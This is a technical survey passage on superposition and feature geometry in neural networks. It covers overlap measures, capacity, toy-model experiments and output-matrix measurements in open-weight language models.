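The assumption of zero means is easier to relax. Features that are either absent or positive have positive means, which add a constant amount of cross-talk to each reading. Subtracting a fixed offset removes this cross-talk, and the formula then holds with σ² as the variance around the mean.

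### Four vectors in a plane

With a ReLU readout, the sign of each overlap matters. Elhage and colleagues write out the toy model's error when only feature i is active, with value 1. If all features are equally important, the error on the inactive features is Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_j · w_i + b_j)². If the offsets b_j are zero, only positive overlaps contribute.

The following three arrangements of four unit vectors show how much this can matter. All are tight frames, so they have the same weight overlap and the same error under a tied linear readout. The features are nonnegative, and the offsets are zero.

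| Arrangement | Directions | Weight overlap | Part from positive cosines | ReLU readings when one feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated basis | 0°, 0°, 90°, 90° | 4 | 4 | the active feature and its duplicate have equal readings |
| Opposite pairs | 0°, 180°, 90°, 270° | 4 | 0 | exact |
| Fan | 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° | 4 | 3 | one or two neighbours read 71% of the active value |

In the duplicated basis, only the sum of the two values on each axis is recoverable, whatever the decoder.

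With opposite pairs, a feature at 0° with value t gives readings of t, −t, 0 and 0. The ReLU removes the negative reading, which leaves the correct result. The readout is also exact when one feature from each pair is active, and it fails only when both features in a pair are active. The cosine within a pair is 1 in the duplicated basis and −1 in the opposite pairs, and squaring makes these values equal.

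The difference in error is large when features are rare. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others, with p = 0.05. A tied linear readout with suitable offsets has an error of 4p(1 − p) = 0.19 in all three arrangements. The ReLU readout of the opposite pairs has an error of 4p² = 0.01. For the duplicated basis, even the best decoder has an error of 2p(1 − p) = 0.095, the same as storing only two of the features and always predicting p for the other two.

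The fan is an intermediate case. With zero offsets, its ReLU readout leaks into neighbouring features, but negative offsets can remove the leak if every active feature has the value 1. Lengthening the rows to 1.85 and setting each offset to −2.41 makes the readings exact when one feature is active. These settings fail when features vary in strength, because any feature weaker than 0.71 reads as zero.

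If features can also take negative values, the order changes. A value of −1 at 0° gives the same hidden vector as a value of 1 at 180°, so the opposite pairs become as ambiguous as the duplicated basis. The fan still identifies a single active feature, because its four vectors lie on four different lines. This agrees with a classical result, restated by Miller and colleagues, that no two different combinations of at most K features produce the same hidden vector if K < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest absolute cosine between two feature vectors. The bound is 1.21 for the fan, which allows K = 1, and 1 for the other two arrangements, which allows no active features.

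A single opposite pair is the one-dimensional code described in the background, also called the antipodal code. Its error is 2p² with a ReLU readout, compared with p for dropping one feature and outputting 0 for it. With a tied linear readout without offsets, its error is 2p.

Shi and colleagues add that predicting a dropped feature's mean gives a lower error, p(1 − p), than predicting 0. The antipodal code with its ReLU readout beats this stronger baseline only when p is below one third, rather than one half.

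A code with favourable signs can still fail on some inputs. Shi and colleagues give the example of three vectors at 120°, from which a ReLU recovers any single positive feature exactly. But when all three features are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, which is the same hidden vector as when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

### How many dimensions each readout needs

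For larger codes, the required number of dimensions depends on the readout and on whether it has to work for every set of K active features or only for most sets. The table leaves out constants and the allowed error.

| Readout | Active sets covered | Sufficient width | Relevant overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every set | K² log n | the largest overlap, if the readout is tied |
| One tied linear map, random directions | any one fixed set, with high probability | K log n | the typical squared overlap |
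| Sparse optimisation | every set | K log(n/K) | the joint geometry of whole sets of vectors |
| Sparse optimisation | most sets | about K log n, for well-spread vectors | the mean squared overlap, with a mild limit on the largest |

Suppose that feature values lie between −1 and 1 and that the cosine between any two feature directions is at most μ in absolute value. With K active features, the cross-talk on a linear readout is at most Kμ in the worst case, so μ < ε/K keeps it below a tolerance ε. Garg and colleagues show that random directions achieve this for n features with a width of order K² log n/ε².

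They also prove that no linear readout, tied or untied, can do much better, because the width must be at least of order (K²/log K) log(n/K). If M has low rank and diagonal entries near 1, every large group of features must contain a pair with substantial cross-talk. They then use a counting argument to show that some feature receives substantial cross-talk from at least 2K others. At least K of these contributions have the same sign, so when those K features are active together, the total exceeds ε.

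The mean squared overlap can be low even when two tokens are impossible to tell apart. Making two of GPT-2 small's 50,257 embedding rows identical would raise the mean by less than 0.000000001, but no readout could separate those two tokens.

Good recovery is also possible when overlap is high. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular vectors c_i. They form the feature vectors by adding the same long vector to every c_i, and the readouts by adding a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first. The feature vectors can then have cosines of about 0.9 with one another, but the required width still grows as K² log n, with a larger constant. Subtracting the average feature vector would remove most of this overlap. The construction depends on long vectors, and Garg and colleagues prove that if the feature vectors and readouts all have lengths close to 1 and the error is small,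 different features must have nearly perpendicular vectors.

Adding an offset and a ReLU to the linear map does not remove the roughly K² requirement. This is consistent with the success of the opposite pairs, whose low average error depends on both members of a pair rarely being active together. A worst-case guarantee has to cover those rare inputs too.

**Linear readouts in the typical case.** Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers one fixed set of K active features and draws the directions at random. Without noise, a tied readout keeps every error below ε with probability at least 1 − η if

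m ≥ (2K/ε²) ln(2n/η).

The width is smaller because cross-talk terms with random signs partly cancel. Their sum typically grows as √K rather than K, and its average square is at most K/m, which is K times the expected squared overlap. An inactive feature receives cross-talk from all K active features, while an active feature receives it from the other K − 1.

For 50,257 features with 20 active, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 2,600 dimensions. The explicit worst-case construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 84,000 for the same tolerance and failure probability. That is more than the number of features, so giving each feature its own dimension would be simpler. But Vompa's probability is over the random choice of directions, so the result does not guarantee that a particular trained matrix meets the error tolerance, even if its mean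 squared overlap is near 1/m.

Basis pursuit, a standard method of sparse optimisation, chooses the feature list x with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed h. With suitable random directions and a width of order K log(n/K), it exactly recovers every list with at most K active features.

A sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires W to nearly preserve the length of every sparse feature list and so constrains whole sets of vectors rather than pairs. The property holds when the largest overlap μ is small enough, because the length distortion for K features is at most (K − 1)μ. But the Welch bound keeps μ above roughly 1/√m when n is much larger than m, so this argument works only for K up to about √m. The property can hold for much larger K, but pairwise overlaps alone are not enough to prove it.

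**Sparse optimisation in the typical case.** *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (Barg, Mazumdar and Wang, 2013) gives a recovery guarantee that depends directly on the mean squared overlap, which it defines by the same formula and calls the mean square coherence. It proves that basis pursuit works for most sets of K active features if the mean squared overlap is at most of order 1/(K log n) and the largest overlap is at most of order (K log³ n)^(−1/4). When the vectors are close to evenly spread, the mean squared overlap is about 1/m, so the first condition requires a width of order K log n. The condition on the largest overlap is much weaker than the ε/K condition in the linear worst case, and K can exceed √m.

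Similar names in this literature refer to different quantities. Barg, Mazumdar and Wang (2015), in *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries*, use "mean square coherence" for the largest average squared overlap that any one feature has with the others. *Two are better than one* (2011) combines the largest overlap with an "average coherence", which averages signed inner products, so positive and negative overlaps can cancel.

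The 2015 paper also includes an example using vectors built from Delsarte–Goethals codes, a family of error-correcting codes. These vectors reach the lower limit on mean squared overlap, but with one choice of parameters their largest overlap is m^(−1/3), well above the Welch bound of roughly m^(−1/2). They still satisfy the weaker conditions for most active sets.

"Most sets" means most sets chosen uniformly at random, and the 2013 guarantee for basis pursuit also assumes that the active features have random signs. Features in text do not occur this way. If related features have similar vectors and tend to be active together, the sets that the guarantee excludes may be common in practice.

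## Toy-model experiments, where the features are known

In a toy model, the experimenter generates the features, and so can compare the overlap of their vectors with how well the network recovers each one. Elhage and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind, using the ReLU autoencoder described in the background section. They wanted to know which features the network would store when it had too few dimensions to give every feature a perpendicular vector.

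### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was active on every input, the trained network represented the five most important features with perpendicular vectors and dropped the other 15. Networks trained on sparser features stored more of them, with overlapping vectors. The overlap began among the less important features and reached the most important ones only at higher sparsity. At first the overlapping features formed pairs with opposite vectors, and other arrangements appeared as the number of stored features grew. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

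To separate the effects of importance and sparsity, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the probability that a feature was active from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. Depending on the setting, the network dropped the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

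A simplified calculation shows where the boundaries come from. Suppose that both features are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and that the less important one has importance I. Dropping it and always outputting its mean costs I·p(1 − p). Storing both as an opposite pair costs (1 + I)p². The pair is better if

p < I/(1 + 2I).

For equally important features, this gives the earlier threshold of one third. If one feature is only a tenth as important as the other, p must be below one twelfth. An unimportant feature is worth storing only if collisions are very rare, because each collision also adds error when the important one is read.

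When the network has no offsets, two frequent and important features can also end up pointing in the *same* direction, with w_1 = w_2 ≈ 0.71. Shi and colleagues describe this result, which Tom McGrath calculated in a comment on the original paper. The network then outputs the average of the two values for both features. With on–off features, the loss is p(1 − p), compared with p for dropping one feature and 2p² for an opposite pair, so the aligned pair is best when p is above one third. The aligned and opposite pairs have the same weight overlap, as do the duplicated basis and the opposite pairs compared earlier, but only the opposite pair keeps the features distinguishable.

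Weight overlap can also fall because a network has stopped storing a feature. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features in a plane, each active 5% of the time, and the feature vectors formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four vectors moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, and below a certain frequency the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two perpendicular opposite pairs. With the dropped feature's row removed, weight overlap falls from 7.5 for the pentagon to 4 for the two pairs.

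### How much of a dimension each feature gets

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of stored features rose in steps as Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser. Over a wide range of sparsity, the network used half a dimension per stored feature, because most of the features were in opposite pairs. To examine individual features, they defined the *feature dimensionality*

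D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²,

where the sum includes j = i. A feature whose vector is perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and a dropped feature has 0.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use the name *capacity* and write

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)².

The two definitions are equivalent, as Shi and colleagues show by multiplying the top and bottom of D_i by |w_i|².

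If all the vectors have length 1, then 1/C_i = 1 + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)². Subtracting 1 and adding up the features gives

weight overlap = Σ_i (1/C_i − 1).

A feature with half a dimension therefore adds 1 to weight overlap, and a feature with a tenth of a dimension adds 9.

Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities add up to at most m. Combining this with the identity above is another way to derive the lower limit on weight overlap. Unit vectors reach that limit when every feature has a capacity of m/n.

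In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, features formed several regular shapes. The table gives the capacity of a feature in each shape and the overlap when copies of the shape fill 30 dimensions, with the copies in mutually perpendicular subspaces.

| Shape | Features in dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Features stored in 30 dimensions | Weight overlap | Mean squared overlap |
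|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | 3/4 | 40 | 13.3 | 0.0085 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | 2/3 | 45 | 22.5 | 0.0114 |
| Opposite pair | 2 in 1 | 1/2 | 60 | 60 | 0.0169 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 2/5 | 75 | 112.5 | 0.0203 |
| Square antiprism | 8 in 3 | 3/8 | 80 | 133.3 | 0.0211 |

All five totals are the lowest possible for that number of features. In this setting, weight overlap rises with superposition density over a useful range, because there are fewer than three features per dimension. But once the dropped rows are removed, counting the remaining rows gives the same information.

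The shapes often combined. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle and an opposite pair. Each feature in the triangle had a capacity of 2/3 and each in the pair had 1/2, instead of all five having 3/5. During training, the loss dropped suddenly when features jumped from one capacity to another. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this tidy geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

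Capacity handles dropped features better than weight overlap because it uses the lengths of the vectors. For example, a vector of length 1 and a vector of length 0.1 at 45° to it have capacities of 0.995 and 0.02, so the short vector barely reduces the long one's capacity. After both are scaled to length 1, each has a capacity of 0.67 and weight overlap is 1. The identity above holds only for the scaled vectors.

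Crowding also made these networks more vulnerable to small changes in their inputs. Elhage and colleagues changed inputs in the directions that would do the most damage, by at most 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, because overlap lets a change in one feature alter the readings of many others. Training the networks to resist such changes reduced superposition, but eliminating it took training against changes as large as 80% of the input length.

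### When sharing lowers the loss

Scherlis and colleagues study a network in which the squared overlaps are an exact part of the loss. Its target is a single number, Σ a_i x_i², where a_i is the importance of feature i. The network computes h = Wᵀx and outputs |h|² plus an offset. Expanding the square gives

|h|² = Σ_i |w_i|² x_i² + Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j) x_i x_j.

The products x_i x_j do not occur in the target, so each overlapping pair adds an error. If the features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and the offset is optimal, the expected loss is

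(κ − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − a_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²,

where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value. The last sum is the raw score from the discussion of Gram matrices. Positive and negative overlaps cost the same here, unlike in the ReLU autoencoder.

Sparse features have high kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed over an interval centered at zero, then κ = 1.8/p. As features become rarer, the network gains more from getting the lengths of the vectors right, and the overlaps matter less in comparison.

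The total capacity is at most m, so the best solution keeps giving capacity to a feature until another feature would benefit more. Scherlis and colleagues show that this leads to a threshold λ, which depends on all the importances and on m. For κ above 3:

- a feature with a_i above λ gets its own dimension
- a feature with a_i below 2λ/(κ − 1) gets none
- a feature between these values shares, with C_i = ((κ − 1)a_i/λ − 2)/(κ − 3).

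If κ is 3 or less, features don't share at any level of importance. With the feature values described above, sharing is therefore possible only if p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, κ is 36, and a feature shares if its importance is between λ/17.5 and λ.

This broadly matches the ReLU autoencoder, but the geometry differs. The shared features of the quadratic network form one large group in which every vector may overlap with every other, while those of the ReLU autoencoder usually form small, separate groups. With six features in three dimensions, a feature's capacity in the ReLU autoencoder stays near 1/2 over a large range of importance and sparsity. The task and the activation function therefore affect which features interfere, even when capacity is the same.

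### Loss and overlap at different widths

These early experiments compared networks trained on different data. Liu and colleagues instead studied how the loss changes with the number of dimensions, and they set the degree of superposition themselves. In their version, features differ in frequency rather than importance. Feature i is active with probability p_i and, when active, takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. On average, one feature is active per input.

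Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through the weight decay γ. When γ is positive, only features with enough effect on the loss keep a long vector. When γ is negative, every feature's vector is pulled towards length 1, which makes the network store features that it might otherwise drop. The main experiments used 1,000 features, six widths from 10 to 100 dimensions, and ten values of γ between −1 and 1. The frequency of the i-th feature was proportional to 1/i^α, with 17 values of α between 0 and 2. A second set of networks had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

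**Weak superposition.** With enough positive weight decay, the network stored about m features, with almost no weight overlap among them. The loss came from the dropped features and was about 4/3 of their summed frequencies. For example, a network that perfectly stores 100 of 1,000 equally frequent features still has 90% of the loss of one that stores none. When α was above 1, the loss fell roughly as 1/m^(α−1). Weight overlap among the stored features gives no information about the loss.

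With negative γ, the networks showed strong superposition, storing nearly all the features. Liu and colleagues fitted the larger networks' loss to 1/m^a, where m is the width. The exponent a was 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank i, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they fell as 1/i^1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly.

Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to interference, whose squared error is proportional to the squared overlap. For evenly spread vectors, the squared overlap averages about 1/m, so the loss should also fall as 1/m. This is an approximation, because they could not solve for the best weights.

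Whether more overlap goes with higher or lower loss depends on what the experimenter varies. At a fixed width, the strongly superposed networks had more overlap than the weakly superposed ones and a much lower loss when features were sparse. The wider networks had less overlap and also a lower loss. Comparing two models' weight overlap therefore cannot show which one reconstructs its features better unless one also knows whether they have the same width and store the same features.

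#### What training changes

The rows of the strongly superposed networks fell into two groups, with lengths a little above and a little below 1. Frequent features were more likely to be in the longer group, which Liu and colleagues call strongly represented. This group contained up to about m²/2 features, close to the largest possible size of an equiangular tight frame. The mean squared overlap between its rows was about 1/m, the same as for random vectors.

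In most of the networks, however, the squared overlaps in this group varied much less than they would for random vectors, and their variance could be near zero when features were about equally frequent. The mean shows little of this difference because it cannot fall far below its value for random vectors. For 1,000 unit vectors in 100 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is 0.0100 if the vectors are random and cannot be lower than 0.0090. The standard deviation is 0.0139 for random vectors, but a good arrangement can reduce it almost to zero.

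Reducing the spread helps because smaller offsets can then remove the interference. Among 1,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions, the largest cosine would be about 0.45, whereas in an arrangement that reached the Welch bound, every cosine would have a magnitude of 0.095. A small negative offset can remove interference of 0.095 from an inactive feature, but removing 0.45 takes a large offset, which would also erase weak values of the feature itself. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same mean squared overlap but very different errors.

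Less frequent features had larger overlaps. When Liu and colleagues included all the rows, the mean squared overlap could be higher than 1/m, but it was still proportional to it.

#### Skewed frequencies

When frequencies fell steeply with rank, the loss no longer followed the mean squared overlap. The exponent of the loss rose above 1 and was close to 2(α − 1), while the mean squared overlap over all rows kept falling as 1/m. At α = 2, doubling the width should divide the loss by about four but only halve the mean squared overlap.

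Liu and colleagues offer a rough explanation. If the m²/2 most frequent features overlap so little that they add almost nothing to the loss, the remaining loss is at most proportional to the summed frequency of the rarer features. For α above 1, this sum falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)). They tested the idea with widths from 50 to 150, where m²/2 exceeds 1,000 and all the features could be in the well-separated group. The exponent again stayed near 1 for α below 1.5. It still rose for larger α, but by less than the formula predicts. They suggest that the separation between features probably declines gradually as features become rarer, instead of dropping at a fixed rank.

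In these networks the variance of the overlaps could be larger than for random vectors, because frequent features had more room than rare ones, which made the overlaps uneven. A high variance therefore does not mean that training failed to arrange the vectors. Weighting the squared overlaps by frequency, much as in the earlier error formula for features with unequal variances, would bring the score closer to the loss, but this requires the frequencies as well as the weights.

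The loss also depends on the number of active features. When Liu and colleagues raised the average number per input from 1 to about 7.5, with α = 1, the loss rose roughly in proportion, but its exponent with width did not change. *Emergent phases of superposition* reports a different result over larger ranges of width. The critical width, above which the network stores every feature, grows in proportion to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. Below the critical width, the loss is proportional to the number of active features and depends weakly on width. Above it, the loss falls as 1/m and grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. The 1/m law is thus limited to networks above the critical width, and the two papers disagree about how the loss in those networks depends on the number of active features.

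All of these comparisons have the same weakness as evidence for weight overlap. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so a loss that falls as 1/m would match the mean overlap even if something else about the width were responsible. The variance results and the runs with skewed frequencies are more informative, and in both cases the plain mean does not capture what affects the loss.

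### Features that occur together

The networks discussed so far had independent features, but many features of text occur together. Elhage and colleagues first tested this with pairs of features that were always active on the same inputs but with different values. When there were enough dimensions, the two vectors in a pair were perpendicular. With fewer dimensions, they lay side by side, so their interference was positive. With three such pairs in a plane, sparse features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more frequent, the two vectors in each pair moved closer until they coincided, and the network stored only the sum of the two values.

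The trained networks often placed features that were never active together in opposite directions. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the feature vectors within each set were nearly perpendicular, and most of the overlap was between the sets. Weight overlap can therefore be high in such a network even though features that are active at the same time barely interfere.

Positive interference can also be useful. Two features that always have the same value t can be stored in one dimension with w_1 = w_2 = 0.71, the same weights as in McGrath's aligned pair. The hidden value is then 1.41t, and each reading is 0.71 × 1.41t = t. The readout is exact because half of each reading comes from the other feature, and without this interference each reading would be only t/2. The squared cosine is 1, the maximum.

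Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) call this effect *constructive interference* in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. It makes a linear readout exact in the case mentioned earlier, where the feature values vary only within a subspace of at most m dimensions. A linear autoencoder then projects onto that subspace, and the interference on feature i is (1 − |w_i|²)x_i, the part of x_i that the feature's own short vector does not supply.

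The projection also needs smaller weights. When a network filters out interference with a ReLU, each stored feature needs a vector of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of stored features, compared with m for the projection. Weight decay therefore favours the projection when m is much smaller than the number of features.

Prieto and colleagues first tested this with 12 artificial features that were correlated in a circle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the vectors by their correlations, much as a linear one did. With 6 to 10 dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. Twelve unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle have a weight overlap of 60, the lowest possible in 2 dimensions. Six mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors have a weight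 overlap of 12, the lowest possible in 6 dimensions. Comparing weight overlap with its lower limit would therefore not distinguish the circle, where interference helps, from the pairs, where it has to be filtered out.

### Storing words from real text

Prieto and colleagues trained the autoencoder on text from Wikipedia to get realistic correlations while keeping the features known. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words. An input covers a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word occurs anywhere in the block and 0 otherwise, so the order of the words is lost. They used about 1.6 million inputs for training and 180,000 for validation.

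The trained networks combined constructive interference with filtering. When "Christmas" was the only active word, its reading was about 0.2 instead of 1. Related words such as "December" raised the reading, and this interference improved it in 81% of the validation inputs that contained "Christmas". When related words were present without "Christmas", the negative offset and the ReLU kept the reading near zero. The drawback was a weak reading when "Christmas" appeared in an unusual context.

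"Beatles" was a more extreme case, as the network recovered almost none of it when no other word was active. On real text, however, the readings explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. This interference would look like a failure to store the features if they were measured only in isolation.

#### Months and Roman numerals

The vectors of the 12 months formed a circle in calendar order, as their correlations did in the text. No two of these vectors were perpendicular, so the months were in superposition, but a linear readout still explained 98% of the variance of the month features.

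Prieto and colleagues then measured overlap within two groups of words, the months and the first ten Roman numerals, as the width increased. They used the off-diagonal Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the raw score. At small widths, the vectors in each group overlapped and had a recognisable order. As the width increased, the months' vectors became nearly perpendicular and their norm fell towards zero. When this happened, the Roman numerals' vectors still overlapped and kept their order. They connect this difference with frequency, because month names are more common and so receive more capacity.

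A single average over all 10,000 words would combine groups at these different stages. A group's norm can also fall because its vectors become shorter, so the interpretation here relies on the plots of the vectors.

#### The effect of weight decay

With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters, such as sports, verbs and proper names. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, positive weight decay instead removed superposition by making the networks drop features. The results differ because Prieto and colleagues' features were correlated and Liu and colleagues' were independent. Correlated features can share directions and be stored with shorter vectors. Independent features cannot help the network recover one another, so shrinking the weights makes it store fewer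 of them. The effect of weight decay on overlap in a language model may therefore depend on how correlated its features are.

Words formed clusters by meaning even when the network stored them poorly, with the readout explaining less than 30% of the variance. For example, the network placed a rare medical term near other medical terms but could not recover whether that particular term was present. High overlap can therefore mean either that several features support one another or that the network can recover only what they have in common.

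#### One matrix, two densities

Prieto and colleagues counted how many words were recoverable in a network with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5. A linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed the nonlinear decoder. The remaining 5,405 are in neither group, presumably because neither decoder reached the threshold for them.

These counts give a superposition density of 5.7 words per dimension with both decoders, but only 0.65 with a linear one. Dividing the number of words by the number of dimensions gives 12.5. All three figures describe the same weights, which have a single value of weight overlap. The counts would also change with the threshold, and 0.5 is lenient, since a readout can miss up to half of a word's variance and still count.

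The amount of text in each input also matters. With larger blocks of text, more words were active at once, but their correlations were stronger, and fewer directions accounted for 95% of the variance. A linear readout could then reproduce more of the autoencoder's output. More active features would mean more interference if the features were independent, but here the stronger correlations made the interference more useful.

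#### Overlap without superposition

Vectors can also overlap because they contain values of the same few features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, with a learned vector for each of 1,000 cities. No pair of cities occurred more than once, so the data contained no correlations of the kind found in text. Even so, a linear readout recovered the cities' map coordinates from the vectors, explaining 98% of the variance for held-out cities. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

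The network mainly needs two features, the coordinates, which do not have to overlap. Treating each of the 1,000 cities as a feature makes cities with similar coordinates appear to interfere. Any measure that assigns one feature to each row of a matrix can therefore overstate interference, since similar rows may share properties instead of competing for space.

Prieto and colleagues used autoencoders with tied readouts for their main experiments. They found the same clusters and circles in a second collection of web text and in a small transformer with two layers, 768 dimensions and a 16,000-word vocabulary. The rows for the months in the transformer's tied output matrix again lay on a circle in calendar order. The transformer's task was to report which words had already appeared in the text, which rewards storing co-occurring words more directly than predicting the next token does. Prieto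 and colleagues do not have a full theory of when constructive interference or filtering dominates.

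## Measurements of the output matrix in open-weight models

Liu and colleagues extended their toy-model analysis to trained language models by treating each token as a feature and the output matrix as W. They used four open-weight model families, OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's OPT, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and EleutherAI's Pythia. The mean squared overlap of the rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, with visible scatter.

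The strongly superposed toy networks show the same trend, and their loss also falls roughly as 1/m. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that language models are in strong superposition, and that interference between the vectors helps explain why wider models have lower loss.

### Random rows follow the same trend

The trend in overlap is weak evidence for this argument, because the overlap in a randomly initialized output matrix would fall on the same 1/m line. The trend alone does not show that training arranged the rows or that their overlap causes the loss.

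*Emergent phases of superposition* presents a theory of the toy model that supports the first half of this objection. The theory replaces the interference on each feature with random noise, whose variance depends on the number and strength of the active features and on the lowest possible mean squared overlap, which is close to 1/m when features far outnumber dimensions. It uses no other information about the arrangement of the vectors. With 10,000 features, 50 of them active on average, its predictions agreed well with the loss of trained networks, though they were slightly too high once the networks stored every feature. Interference can therefore produce a loss that falls as 1/m even if the vectors are arranged no better than random ones.

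### Row lengths, token frequencies and loss

Liu and colleagues also give three kinds of evidence that do not depend on the angles between rows. The first is row length. In the toy model, a dropped feature's vector has a length close to zero, but the language models' rows have clearly non-zero lengths. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives figures for GPT-2, which uses one matrix for both input and output. In GPT-2 small, the rows of this matrix have an average length of 3.96, and half have lengths between 3.67 and 4.25.

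Row length is harder to interpret in a language model than in the toy model. A token that never occurs in the training text starts training with a non-zero row, and adding the same vector to every row changes the rows' lengths but not the output probabilities. A long row therefore does not show that the model has learned when to predict the token.

The second kind of evidence is token frequency, which falls roughly as 1/rank. This corresponds to α ≈ 1 in the toy model, where strong superposition gives a loss close to 1/m. Weak superposition would give an exponent of about α − 1, or nearly 0, so the loss would hardly fall with width.

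For the third, Liu and colleagues measured the models' loss on several text datasets and fitted

L = C/m^a + L_0,

with one exponent a for all the models and a separate constant L_0 for each combination of model family and dataset. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. They compared this with Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on model size and the amount of data. Converting the published exponent for the number of parameters into one for width gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

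If tokens are the relevant features, their frequencies and the loss together favour strong over weak superposition. If the relevant features are something else, their frequencies are unknown, so this comparison is not possible.

The first fit also has a confound, since wider models usually have more layers. If the number of layers ℓ grows in proportion to width, a loss that falls as 1/ℓ cannot be distinguished from one that falls as 1/m. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, therefore fitted about 200 Chinchilla results with separate terms for width, depth and the number of training tokens. The exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for training tokens. The formula had seven fitted parameters and an average error of 0.4%. This is better evidence for a loss term that falls as 1/m, although the fit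 did not use measurements of overlap.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, now argue that the width exponent is fixed at 1 and that the data and the details of the architecture affect only the coefficient. They tested this on Pythia by fixing the exponents and fitting only the coefficients. For width and depth, they fitted three numbers to the six largest models, and they consider this part of the evidence less conclusive because the range of sizes is limited. They also discuss the more common view that the loss follows a power law because the data do. On that view, a model learns the most frequent or important features first, and the exponent depends on how quickly frequency or importance declines.

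Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support an interpretation of the output matrix but do not identify the mechanism behind the whole network's loss. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. Experiments that change overlap during training are closer to such a test than comparisons between finished models.

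### From overlap to cross-entropy loss

The toy model minimises squared error, whereas a language model minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. Liu and colleagues connect the two with an approximate argument:

1. When token i is correct, suppose that the hidden state is h = w_i/|w_i|, a vector of length 1 along that token's row.
2. If every row has length s, the correct token has a score of s, and every other token j has a score of s·c_ij, where c_ij is the cosine between the two rows.
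3. The loss is then ln(e^s + Σ_{j≠i} e^(s·c_ij)) − s.
4. If the cosines are small, e^(s·c) is approximately 1 + s·c + ½s²c².

Suppose also that positive and negative cosines cancel, so that the terms with c add up to nearly zero, and that n is much larger than e^s. The average loss is then approximately

ln n − s + ½s²q,

where q is the mean squared overlap. If q is 1/m and s does not depend on width, the last term falls as 1/m.

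According to Luisto, the average row length s falls from 3.96 in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, to 3.68 in GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024. The drop is only 7%, but the interference term depends on s². With q = 1/m, the term would fall roughly as 1/m^1.5 between these two models instead of as 1/m, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

The assumption that the hidden state has length 1 is a bigger problem. For a matrix with GPT-2 small's shape and row length, the formula gives a loss of about 6.9, which means the correct token has a probability of about 0.1%. Interference contributes only 0.01 to this loss. The loss would be high mainly because a hidden state of length 1 can hardly raise one token's score above the 50,256 others.

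Real hidden states are longer, because normalisation before the output matrix gives them a length of about √m (27.7 for m = 768), apart from any learned rescaling. A hidden state of that length along row i would give the correct token a score of about 110. With random rows, the other scores would be centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 4, so the loss would be practically zero. The second-order approximation also fails at this length, because the exponents are no longer small. The dependence on width disappears too, because the variance of the interfering scores is m·s²·q, which equals s² when q is 1/m.

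A real model's loss therefore cannot come from hidden states that point exactly along the correct row. Text often has several plausible continuations, so the best hidden state must raise all their scores at once. Overlap between those tokens' rows may then reduce the loss, whereas in the expansion, which assumes a single correct token, every squared cosine adds to it.

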